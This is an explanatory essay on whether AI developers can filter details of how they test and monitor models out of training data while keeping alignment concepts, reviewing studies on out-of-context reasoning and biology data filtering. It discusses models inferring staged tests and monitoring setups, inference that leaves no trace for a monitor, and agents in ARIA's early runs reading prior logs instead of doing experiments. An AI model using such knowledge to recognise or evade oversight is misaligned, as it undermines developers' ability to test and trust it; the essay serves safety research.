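Information theory provides a measure for the cases in between. Entropy, written H, is the amount of uncertainty about something, counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If there are n equally likely possibilities, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of n, so 8 possibilities make 3 bits and 16 make 4. Let D stand for the operational details and C for the alignment concepts that the filter keeps. Then

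H(D|C) = H(D) − I(D;C)

H(D) is the uncertainty about the details for someone who doesn't know the concepts. The mutual information I(D;C) is how much knowing the concepts reduces that uncertainty on average, and the conditional entropy H(D|C) is the uncertainty that remains.

If the concepts entail the details, as in the family example, H(D|C) is zero and a perfect reasoner can work out the details even after they are removed. I(D;C) is zero if the concepts have no bearing on the details. Step 2 of the objection, that the purpose narrows the form, means only that I(D;C) is greater than zero, which is almost certainly true. To conclude that removal is pointless, one would have to show that H(D|C) is small, which is a much stronger claim.

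As an illustration, suppose a chain of hardware shops checks on its clerks in one of 16 possible ways, on one of four days. That makes 64 arrangements. If all are equally likely, the entropy is 6 bits.

A clerk then learns that the purpose is to see how staff behave when they think nobody is checking. This rules out 12 of the 16 methods, such as written exams and announced inspections. In three of the remaining four, a stranger poses as a customer and buys something, returns something or asks for advice. The fourth is a hidden camera. Each method could be used on any of four days, so 16 of the 64 arrangements are left. Learning the purpose has reduced the clerk's uncertainty by 2 bits, from 6 to 4.

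If the clerk now guesses the exact arrangement, she will be right 1 time in 16, which is better than the earlier 1 in 64 but still poor. If she guesses only that somebody will pose as a customer, she will be right in 12 of the 16 arrangements, or 75 percent of the time. Before she knew the purpose, that guess would have been right in 12 of 64, or about 19 percent of the time.

So the same knowledge lets a model guess the general form well but the specifics poorly. Two people who disagree about whether a model can infer how developers test it may both be right if they have different levels of detail in mind.

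Each additional independent choice between two equally likely options adds one bit and halves the chance of guessing all the specifics exactly. If the chain also includes ten such choices (kettle or toaster, receipt or no receipt, and so on), the chance falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 16,384. A written test scenario can easily contain more choices than that, although many of them won't matter to whoever is trying to guess.

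### What greater capability can't add

H(D|C) measures the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect reasoner who knows the concepts, so the 4 bits in the example don't depend on the clerk's ability. A less able clerk may be left with more uncertainty, for example by failing to see that the purpose rules out written exams. A more able clerk gets closer to the 4-bit limit but can't go below it without new information, because the purpose doesn't determine the day of the test.

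This is a problem for the version of the objection that relies on models becoming more capable. Greater capability helps a model infer what the kept text already determines or makes likely. It doesn't help with arbitrary choices unless the model also gets new evidence, for example by searching the web or from a prompt that describes the test, as in the tiger example. Experiments on inference from scattered training data address how close present models come to this limit.

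The example understates how much one can guess, because it treats all 16 remaining arrangements as equally likely, while people have habits. Suppose the chain uses one arrangement half of the time and the other 15 equally often the rest of the time. The entropy then drops from 4 bits to just under 3, and the clerk's best exact guess is right 1 time in 2 instead of 1 in 16. She could exploit this only if she knew about the habit, but she might well learn of it from general descriptions of how such tests usually work.

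An experiment on invented authors suggests that habits can reveal a fair amount of missing information. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) includes a comparison model trained on the profiles of some fictitious authors but not on those of the authors in the test. It gave some of the missing information in answer to 23.75 percent of direct questions, compared with 98.25 percent for a model trained on everything. The comparison model can't have held a hidden copy of the facts, because they were made up and it had never trained on them.

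The published examples look like ordinary guesses. The model said that none of a writer's works had become films or series, which is the safe answer for most writers. It suggested historical fiction when asked whether a romance author had tried other genres. The paper attributes these answers to the similarity between the missing profiles and the ones the model had trained on. The rate was only 3.6 percent for questions that didn't name the author, but even the model that had trained on everything reached only 15.6 percent on those questions.

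These results partly support both sides. Nearly a quarter of the direct answers contained a detail that had been filtered out, even though nothing in the remaining data entailed it. But the rest did not, and the invented profiles all followed one template, which probably makes them easier to guess than the work of many testing teams.

### Purpose, form and instance

A model can derive the purpose of oversight, though under partial exclusion it doesn't have to. It can only guess the form, since several forms can serve the same purpose, but the guess will often be good. The purpose rules out most forms, and ordinary knowledge of exams, audits and inspections suggests which of the rest people tend to use. Step 2 is mostly right at this level. If a filter removed every general description of a staged test, a capable model could probably still guess most of what was removed.

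The instance is largely arbitrary, so step 2 fails for most of its details. Some details are less arbitrary than they look, since a manager who wants a time limit is more likely to pick five minutes than seven. But a model would have to guess many such choices correctly to reconstruct a whole test.

A removed instance can still follow from other instances, and this is where deep unlearning matters most for a filter. Suppose the hardware chain destroys the tester's script but keeps his expense claim, which lists a kettle and a train ticket to Leeds for the second Thursday in March. Anyone who reads the claim can work out most of what was in the script without knowing the purpose. Similarly, a filter might catch the description of a test but miss a results table, a news report or a post-mortem that reveals most of it. The developer would have to remove those as well, which would make the exclusion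 less "partial".

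## Do language models piece together knowledge that their training data only hints at?

Step 3 of the objection is that a capable model can infer facts it hasn't read from those it has. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts spread over the training data, none of which is in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Connecting the Dots* because they worried that a developer might filter every statement of a hazardous fact out of the training data but leave indirect evidence, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. They wanted to know whether a model could infer the deleted fact from those hints, without seeing the hints again and without writing out any reasoning.

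### A city known only by its distances

In their best-known experiment, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337", which was, for example, 16,900 km from Sydney. No document named the city, but together the distances identify it as Paris. The distance from Sydney places the city on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second known city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points at most, and a third distance usually shows which point is correct. To prevent shortcuts, the researchers added noise to the distances and left out every known city within 2,000 km of the target.

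The researchers used five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements per city. They then asked kinds of questions that the fine-tuning data didn't contain. When asked which city the label stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for picking one of the five at random. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked about a common food in the unknown city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they put 57 percent probability on the right answer.

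The study had four other tasks:

- **Coins.** The models trained on individual flips of labelled coins and had to state how biased each coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time takes at least 122 flips, at 90 percent confidence. The models' answers weren't very accurate, but they differed enough for the researchers to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.
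- **Functions.** The models saw inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions with random names, then had to write the definitions. They managed this for most of the functions, and in a separate run even for unusual ones such as x + 883. They struggled with some that combined multiplication and addition.
- **Mixture of functions.** The outputs came from two functions, but the data contained no function names and no hint that there were two. The models identified the pair more often than chance, though still poorly.
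- **Parity learning.** Each hidden variable was 0 or 1, and the models saw only whether sums of several variables were odd or even. GPT-3.5 put 80 percent probability on the correct values on average.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models (they skipped Functions because of the cost). On the city task, GPT-4 also predicted distances more accurately, with an average error of about 180 km compared with GPT-3.5's 280 km, which may explain part of its lead. On the other three, it was better at inferring the underlying information but no better at the training task. The researchers took this as a sign that the ability may grow with scale, but warned that the two models could also differ in design and fine-tuning method.

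The researchers were cautious about what the results meant for safety. Scores varied a lot between training runs and with the wording of the prompt, especially for the more complicated hidden structures. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that mattered for safety, which would need much more complex reasoning. The datasets were also made specifically for the experiments. In ordinary pretraining, the hints would be scattered among huge numbers of irrelevant documents, which could make the inference harder, although the greater variety of text could also help.

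The models did poorly only on the mixture task, which is probably the most relevant to a filtered corpus. In the city task, every hint carries the same label, so the model can link what it learns to that label. Hints about how a developer tests its models would often share no label. They might share one if a filter removed the description of a published test but left its name in results tables and news reports.

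### Two facts that models failed to combine

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that models had almost no ability to make a much simpler inference. An example is working out when Stephen Hawking was born after learning that Joe Biden was born in 1942 and that Hawking was born in the same year as Biden. The researchers used invented people so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They fine-tuned each model until it answered more than 90 percent of questions about the training facts correctly, then asked it for a conclusion that followed from two of those facts.

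The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama2-13B-Chat answered correctly on the easier version of each task. For the last column, the researchers also trained the model to write down the relevant facts before answering.

| Inference | Chance | Facts in separate training texts | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt | Trained to recall facts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
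| From two birth years to whether they match | 50 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100 | 93.5 |
| From one birth year and a match to the other birth year | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100 | 7.5 |
| From two matches to a third | 50 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 | 52.0 |

The model could nearly always combine the two facts when they were in the prompt, but it did no better than guessing when they were only in its training data, even if they appeared next to each other there. Four other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters gave similar results. Showing the model thousands of worked examples of the inference barely helped, which suggests that the difficulty was in retrieving the facts rather than in the logic.

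Part of the conflict with *Connecting the Dots* probably arises because making the inference helps a model predict its training data in the city experiment but not with the birth-year data. Once a model has worked out that the city is Paris, it can use that fact to predict thousands of distances. A model trained on the birth-year data can predict all of the text by memorising each fact separately, and the conclusion never appears in that text.

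Under partial exclusion, some removed details would be like the city and others like the birth years. If hundreds of retained documents make more sense given a particular fact about a developer's testing, training pushes the model towards that fact. If the fact follows only from combining a sentence in a news report with a line in a post-mortem, nothing in training pushes the model to combine them. A filter that removes most traces of a detail may therefore keep the model from inferring it, even if a careful human reader could still do so from the traces that remain.

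### What changes inside the model

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied the internal workings of Gemma 3 12B as it performed several tasks similar to the city task. Gemma 3 12B is a Google model about as large as the one that failed on birth years. The researchers fine-tuned it by training a small set of additional weights. On most tasks, adding such weights to a single layer worked at least as well as adding them to every layer.

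They then recorded what the extra weights added to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The addition pointed in nearly the same direction whether the model was reading a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. So fine-tuning had mostly produced a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model's activations towards some concept. When the researchers extracted this vector and used it alone, the model could still make the inference, though less reliably. They could also train such a vector directly.

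In one task, the model was trained to choose the safer of two options, without labels marking which was safer. The words most closely associated with the resulting vector included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions". Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model already has an internal representation of the concept and that fine-tuning only steers the model toward it. On this account, a model that works out that City 50337 is Paris already knew about Paris from pretraining and learns only that the label refers to it.

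If they are right, inference during training works best when the answer is something the model already knows. A model should therefore infer the idea of a staged test more easily than a particular scenario that the filter removed, because it has no existing concept of that scenario. But models can sometimes infer unfamiliar answers too. GPT-3.5 could define x + 883, which it had probably seldom seen as a function in its own right, presumably because it knew about addition and the number 883.

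The explanation is also incomplete. On the city and function tasks, the words associated with the vectors made no obvious sense. When all the layers were fine-tuned, the model inferred almost nothing on those two tasks, and every method failed when the model had to report that a trigger changed its behavior. The same model could succeed or fail depending on technical choices in its training.

### Naming a chatbot from its behaviour

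In the experiments so far, models had to infer a hidden fact from many observations. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, instead asked whether a model can use descriptions from its training data to explain something it sees later. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replied in German, Albatross gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that began with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them.

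The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of the habits, and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time before seeing any replies, and this rose to at least 84 percent after one or more replies in German. It showed no such increase for the other two chatbots, and for one of them, Axolotl, seeing the characteristic replies made it less likely to give the right name. GPT-4o mini didn't show the effect for any of the chatbots.

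A further experiment trained GPT-4o over successive rounds to use more words that begin with vowels. A model already trained on the descriptions reached about 50 percent after four rounds, while one that hadn't been took seven. The model trained on the descriptions also became more likely to call itself Axolotl in the early rounds, but this tendency later declined, possibly because the new training made it forget the descriptions.

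This study is sometimes relevant to the same worry as *Connecting the Dots*, but supports a different conclusion about filtering. GPT-4o could name Pangolin because its training data contained a description of Pangolin. The comparison models, which hadn't read the descriptions, never identified the chatbots, and they couldn't have worked out an arbitrary name by reasoning. Imran and colleagues point out that pretraining data can include details of how developers monitor untrusted models, and that a future model might use those details when they become relevant. That is a reason to remove the details, provided the model can't reconstruct them.

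### Inference during training and inference while answering

A model could reconstruct a missing fact during training and store the conclusion in its weights, so that it can answer immediately when asked. Or it could store only the separate facts and combine them while answering, by writing them down and reasoning from them.

*Connecting the Dots* measures inference during training. Its fine-tuned models had to answer without a chain of thought. For comparison, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, again without a chain of thought. The model did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. This suggests that the fine-tuned models weren't recalling a few distances and working out the city when asked.

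In the birth-year study, Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy at comparing two birth years rose from 50.8 to 93.5 percent when it recalled both years in its answer. The comparison itself was no easier, but once the years were written down, the model could compare them as it already could when they were given in a prompt.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, routinely piece together knowledge that their training data only hints at. Such a model can note what a test is for, list the usual ways to run such a test, and rule out those that don't fit the situation. Each line it writes becomes part of the text it uses to work out the next. The low scores of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what reasoning models can infer about oversight, because most of those experiments didn't allow step-by-step reasoning or used models that had to be taught to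 recall facts first.

Even when the model writes things down, it still has to recall the right facts. On the other two birth-year tasks, it recalled the required relationship 0 percent of the time, so its final answers stayed close to chance. Hu and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", where models that have learned that A is B tend to fail when asked about B. Facts that appear in only a handful of phrasings in the training data may be hard to retrieve from an unexpected direction. The purpose of oversight is probably much easier to recall, because many texts explain it in many different ways.

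None of these experiments tested whether a model would do this reasoning unprompted, which step 3 also requires. When a model reasons in writing, the developer can read it. Treutlein et al. and Imran et al. both worry more about inference that leaves no written trace, since a monitor has nothing to check.

### Models that stop at a given year

Historical language models offer a more realistic way to test rederivation. If a developer trains a model only on text from before a certain date, its data lacks all later discoveries, much as if a filter had removed them. Researchers can then see whether the model makes any of those discoveries itself. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, so researchers have to train a historical model from scratch.

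Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether models like this can come up with later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They also mention a question from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Their announcement gives no results for these tests.

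It does report two related experiments. In one, they measured how surprising the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is the number of bits per byte of text:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) ÷ number of bytes

P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the description, so less expected text has a higher score. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

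We would expect that pattern if the model couldn't anticipate later events, but it's weak evidence that it couldn't. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840, found that surprise rose gradually, starting before the cutoff. Surprise also rose for a comparison model whose training data included the work used in the test. Later events may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as a change in the subject or style of the writing. A low surprise score would show only that the model rated a description as plausible, not that it could have produced the description.

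The other experiment tested whether models of this type could learn to program in Python, a language invented long after 1930. The researchers put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts per problem. The historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model did infer something absent from its training data, but the step was small and the prompt supplied nearly all of the material.

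Leakage makes these tests hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with signs of a later date, yet an earlier version of the model still contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version contained some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that project's standard base model also includes some text from after 1900, which is why the project offers a stricter version. Later knowledge got through even though removing everything after a date is a much simpler rule than removing operational details while keeping concepts.

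If a historical model gives the right answer about an event after its training cutoff, it may have inferred the answer or read it in a document that the filter missed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tests models on 2,344 historical events, treats such correct answers as a sign of leakage. That rule makes sense for checking the filter, but a study of rederivation couldn't use it, because every successful inference would count as a leak.

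### Rediscovery without a historical model

Other researchers try to test discovery with ordinary models. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, so that a model has to reconstruct the solution instead of reciting it. But a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it in a rewritten puzzle, so success wouldn't show that it can fill a real gap in its training data.

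Invented worlds avoid this difficulty. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, asks AI agents to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds through experiments. In early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of running experiments. ARIA had to block access to the logs before it could measure discovery. Even then, the agents can collect new evidence, which a model that has only the retained training text can't do.

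Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts that language models can make the greatest discoveries. He grants that they're good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but argues that they lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations from little data, as Einstein did. This is a position paper built around one historical case. Even if he is right, this limit would do little to stop a model from guessing the general form of a test, since familiar exams and inspections already suggest it.

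### When there is no single right answer

In the experiments on cities, coins, functions and birth years, the data determine the answer, or nearly determine it. With thousands of distances, for example, City 50337 can't reasonably be anywhere but Paris. If a model fails, a better one can be expected to succeed, because the evidence it needs is in the data.

Suppose instead that the fine-tuning data had said only that City 50337 was a European capital with famous museums. A capable model might well guess "Paris", perhaps correctly, but Madrid, Vienna and several other cities also fit. The concepts that partial exclusion keeps are more like this description than like the distances. As the entropy example showed, greater capability can't make up for the missing information.

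Real training data would contain both kinds of case. A pass mark that appears in no retained document is like the city with the museums, while a test with results discussed in a hundred news stories may be closer to the city with the distances. *Connecting the Dots* is therefore strong evidence that a filter has to look for indirect traces of a detail as well as direct statements of it, but much weaker evidence that a model could recover the detail once those traces are gone.

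Guesses about oversight would also be harder to score. Researchers didn't have to judge near misses in the experiments on out-of-context reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues could count how often a model said "Paris", and "somewhere in Europe" was wrong. But if a model guesses that its developer uses a staged scenario with a tempting opportunity, and the real test is a different scenario of the same general kind, someone has to decide whether the guess was close enough to matter.

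## What happened when developers filtered narrow specifics and kept the general field?

The closest trials of partial exclusion come from biology and chemistry, where developers tried to remove information that might help someone build a weapon while keeping the ordinary science around it. In these fields, it is easier to measure how close a model comes to the removed knowledge, because researchers have already written exams on it.

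### Removing one corner of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, the biological-risk project that the University of Oxford described, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the whole corpus. For the others, they first removed documents on dual-use biology and kept the rest of the training the same, so any difference in the results should come from the data.

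The researchers' filter first searched more than 400 million documents for 6,178 technical terms, which another AI model had compiled from papers on the target subjects. Over 90 percent of the documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. Even the version that used the most compute needed less than 1 percent of the amount required for training.

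To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public exam with four options per question. It tests fairly harmless background knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the researchers made two harder versions. For one, they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. In the other, the model rates how likely each answer is without seeing the other options, and the highest-rated answer counts as its choice. Guessing scores 25 percent on both.

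The filtered models scored near chance only on the version of the test with separate ratings, where they got between 24 and 27 percent. On multiple choice they got between 34 and 37 percent, compared with 43 percent for the unfiltered model. The filters did little harm to other scores. With the milder filter, the score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, went from 44.9 to 44.8 percent, and the average over four general tests rose slightly. The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by just under two points.

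The researchers also checked whether the filtered model scored lower only because it was less used to exams. They trained it and the unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 practice documents with multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

Next, they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one. Models with a safeguard added after training lost most of its benefit much sooner. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered knowledge at all. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, later went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that relied on data filtering alone.

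The last experiment in *Deep Ignorance* was an open-book exam. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it.

So the filter removed facts but left the ability to use them, as one would expect after keeping the general field. A model that had lost the details of oversight but kept the concepts would probably also understand a description of a test. But the open-book exam doesn't show that a model can do without the description, because the prompt included the missing information, as in the tiger example.

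### A third of a small margin

Chen and colleagues ran a similar trial at Anthropic, also published in August 2025. They filtered harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, then trained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without, on equal numbers of documents. The filter lowered the score on a hazard exam from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would yield 25 percent. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, and those for mathematics were noisy.

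They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filter's 33 percent reduction amounted to only 2.9 points because the unfiltered model knew little of the material. The effect can seem large or small depending on which figure is reported.

The same calculation makes it possible to compare the two studies. The figures for *Deep Ignorance* are for the milder filter.

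| Trial and type of test | Unfiltered (%) | Filtered (%) | Share of the margin over chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7 | 30.8 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice, guessable questions removed | 43.0 | 34.0 | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 84% |

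The two studies used different models and covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but their results on ordinary multiple-choice tests were fairly close. Results differed more between types of test than between the studies. The same filter on the same model removed 42 percent of the margin on one test and 84 percent on another.

Chen and colleagues also had trouble telling their filter what to look for. They compared six kinds of classifier on AI-written test documents. A large model working from written instructions did best but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a smaller, specially trained classifier that came a close second. When they added the large model as a second check on what the smaller one had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the hazard score rose slightly. They suspected this was because real web documents differ from invented ones,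 and because "harmful" has nuances that are hard to put into a prompt.

The line between an operational detail and an alignment concept is also nuanced. A developer could easily build a filter that works well on invented examples of each but badly on real web pages.

### Medicine without biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology, as a harmless stand-in for the real problem. In one version of their filter, the model received the flagged tokens as input but wasn't trained to predict them. In another, they replaced the flagged tokens with a placeholder.

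They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and worked out how far each filter had set the model back:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering. An unfiltered model could have reached the token-filtered model's level in medicine with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing or entrance exams, and the researchers saw no noticeable loss in the subjects they wanted to keep.

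This is encouraging for partial exclusion because it shows that a filter can remove part of a document and keep the rest. But the filter only had to separate medicine from other subjects, and medicine has its own vocabulary, which a classifier can learn. The trial didn't test whether a filter could keep the purpose of a medical procedure while removing the dose.

### An off switch

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative, developed with the research company AE Studio. The researchers add a separate compartment of artificial neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use everything it has already learned, but the training changes mostly or only the virology compartment. After training, the developer can delete the compartment or leave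 it in for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible models.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a subject's compartment from a model with 800 million parameters worked nearly as well as never training on that subject. They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between the models with and without the subject widened as model size increased.

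In one test, researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training data. An ordinary filter treats unlabelled text as harmless, so the model learns from it. The compartments did better because each one still absorbed most of the unlabelled text on its own subject, so deleting a compartment also removed what the model had learned from that text. A filter for oversight details would have the same weakness as the ordinary filter, since the model would still learn from any text the filter failed to recognise.

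Millidge worried that a model without alignment research would make a poor research assistant. The method might also solve this problem, since a developer could leave the compartment in for that job alone. O'Brien has suggested something similar for biology, where almost everyone would use a general model and registered scientists would use a version trained further on the removed material.

Anthropic calls the work preliminary, hasn't used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which may not match how well they would do real tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be "so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly", a warning that applies to filters as much as to compartments.

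In oversight, entanglement matters mainly for general ideas such as the staged test, because a pass mark in one company's test is entangled with very little else.

### Wei's account and O'Brien's questions

Jerry Wei of Anthropic gave an account that contrasts with these results. He began by granting that the approach is attractive. If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, nobody can extract it by tricking the model or stealing its weights.

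He reported that removing only very specific information had small effects and that broader filters had mixed results. Improving the broader filters would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Anthropic decided to rely on classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs and are easier to update.

He gave no numbers. O'Brien, whose own results had been positive, welcomed the account but thought the field needed more evidence before anyone changed their mind. Besides asking whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, he wanted to know:

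- How much did dangerous abilities fall compared with harmless knowledge of neighbouring topics?
- Was the filter a simple list of terms or a more careful process with several stages?
- If the models lost useful knowledge, did Anthropic try to restore it with further training on safe material?
- Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related topics?
- Were the tests like textbook questions, or practical tasks that experts had designed?

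He asked about replacement because, in his own project, replacing the removed documents with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge. If Anthropic didn't do this, its tradeoff may look worse than necessary.

Like Wei, though, O'Brien expected that naive filtering "will struggle with precise interventions". He added that public understanding of the method was too immature to tell how precise it could be. These points matter more for partial exclusion than anything they disagreed about, because partial exclusion is a precise intervention by design.

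### How both sides could be right

The filters may have differed in breadth. *Deep Ignorance* tested a fairly broad filter, whose strict version removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. When the researchers checked the list of terms on a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets. According to EleutherAI's blog post on the study, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the results led the team to think that filtering too little was a more common problem than filtering too much.

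Wei's disappointing result came from filtering "only very specific information", so it is compatible with the success of broader filters. It still counts against partial exclusion, because removing details and keeping concepts resembles Wei's narrow filter more than it resembles the clearest successes, which removed most of a subject and kept the neighbouring ones.

Model size could also explain some of the difference. Roland and colleagues report that, in absolute terms, their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects. Every trial that compared sizes did find that filtering became more effective as models grew, but these trials measured effectiveness by how far the filtered model fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

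In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of words. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then tested how well the models could rank the effects of mutations, scoring each model from −1 to 1. Between the smallest and the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, so the gap between unfiltered and filtered models grew by 0.125.

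That result is encouraging as evidence that filtering sets a model back, but it isn't enough for a company that has to keep a model below a fixed level of danger, because a large enough filtered model may still exceed that level. Wei was writing for such a company, and its models are far larger than any in the published trials.

The tests could matter too. *Deep Ignorance* used factual exam questions, and its models answered without writing out any reasoning. Wei was concerned with whether a model can help someone with a task. That also depends on planning, troubleshooting and general science, so a model could fail the exam and still be of some help.

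Finally, Wei expected tools to make filtering less useful. He said that Anthropic had also tried to filter the material that models would find in their own research, but that this had not given enough assurance. The open-book exam supports his expectation, since a filtered model did nearly as well as an unfiltered one once it had the right page.

Breadth seems the most likely of these explanations for the specific filter's small effect, because Wei himself pointed to that difference. But nobody outside Anthropic can check this without knowing what the company removed and how it tested the models. There may even be no conflict to explain, since Chen and colleagues present a fall of 2.9 points as encouraging, and someone else at the same company could fairly call it a relatively small effect.

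### Leftover text or inference?

If a filtered model still answers some questions correctly, it may have inferred the answers from what the filter kept, as the objection to partial exclusion predicts, read them in documents the filter missed, or picked the right options using test-taking strategies. None of the language-model trials distinguishes between these explanations.

Text that the filter missed could well explain what a model knows about the removed topic, because models can learn a lot from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that contained only occasional French phrases. Anyone who didn't know about those phrases might have concluded that the model had derived French from English.

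*Deep Ignorance* gives the best hint about how test-taking skill affected the scores. Models that knew or had inferred the missing facts should beat chance when rating each answer separately, but the filtered models barely did. They clearly beat chance only when they could compare the options, which suggests that much of their remaining performance came from eliminating wrong answers. Some of that elimination could still be a weak form of inference from general biology. Researchers saw a similar pattern when they tried to attack the models through their internal activations. The attacks raised scores on multiple choice but not on separate ratings.

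The near-chance scores are also modest evidence that models can't rederive the filtered details. These models kept a great deal of biology but couldn't reconstruct the specifics from it. However, they were weak by current standards and had no chance to reason step by step. A much stronger reasoning model with the same gaps might do better, but we can't tell from these trials by how much.

The protein study comes closest to measuring inference. As models got larger, the filtered ones improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to 60 percent. On other proteins, they improved 99 percent as much. Since the filter had removed the viral proteins, the improvement on them must have come from the rest of the data. But that data still included non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so a model could have relied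 on near-copies instead of general principles. Maiwald and colleagues also trained models with a wider filter that removes these lookalikes, which is the right kind of control. In oversight, the lookalikes would be results tables and news reports about a test whose description the filter had removed.

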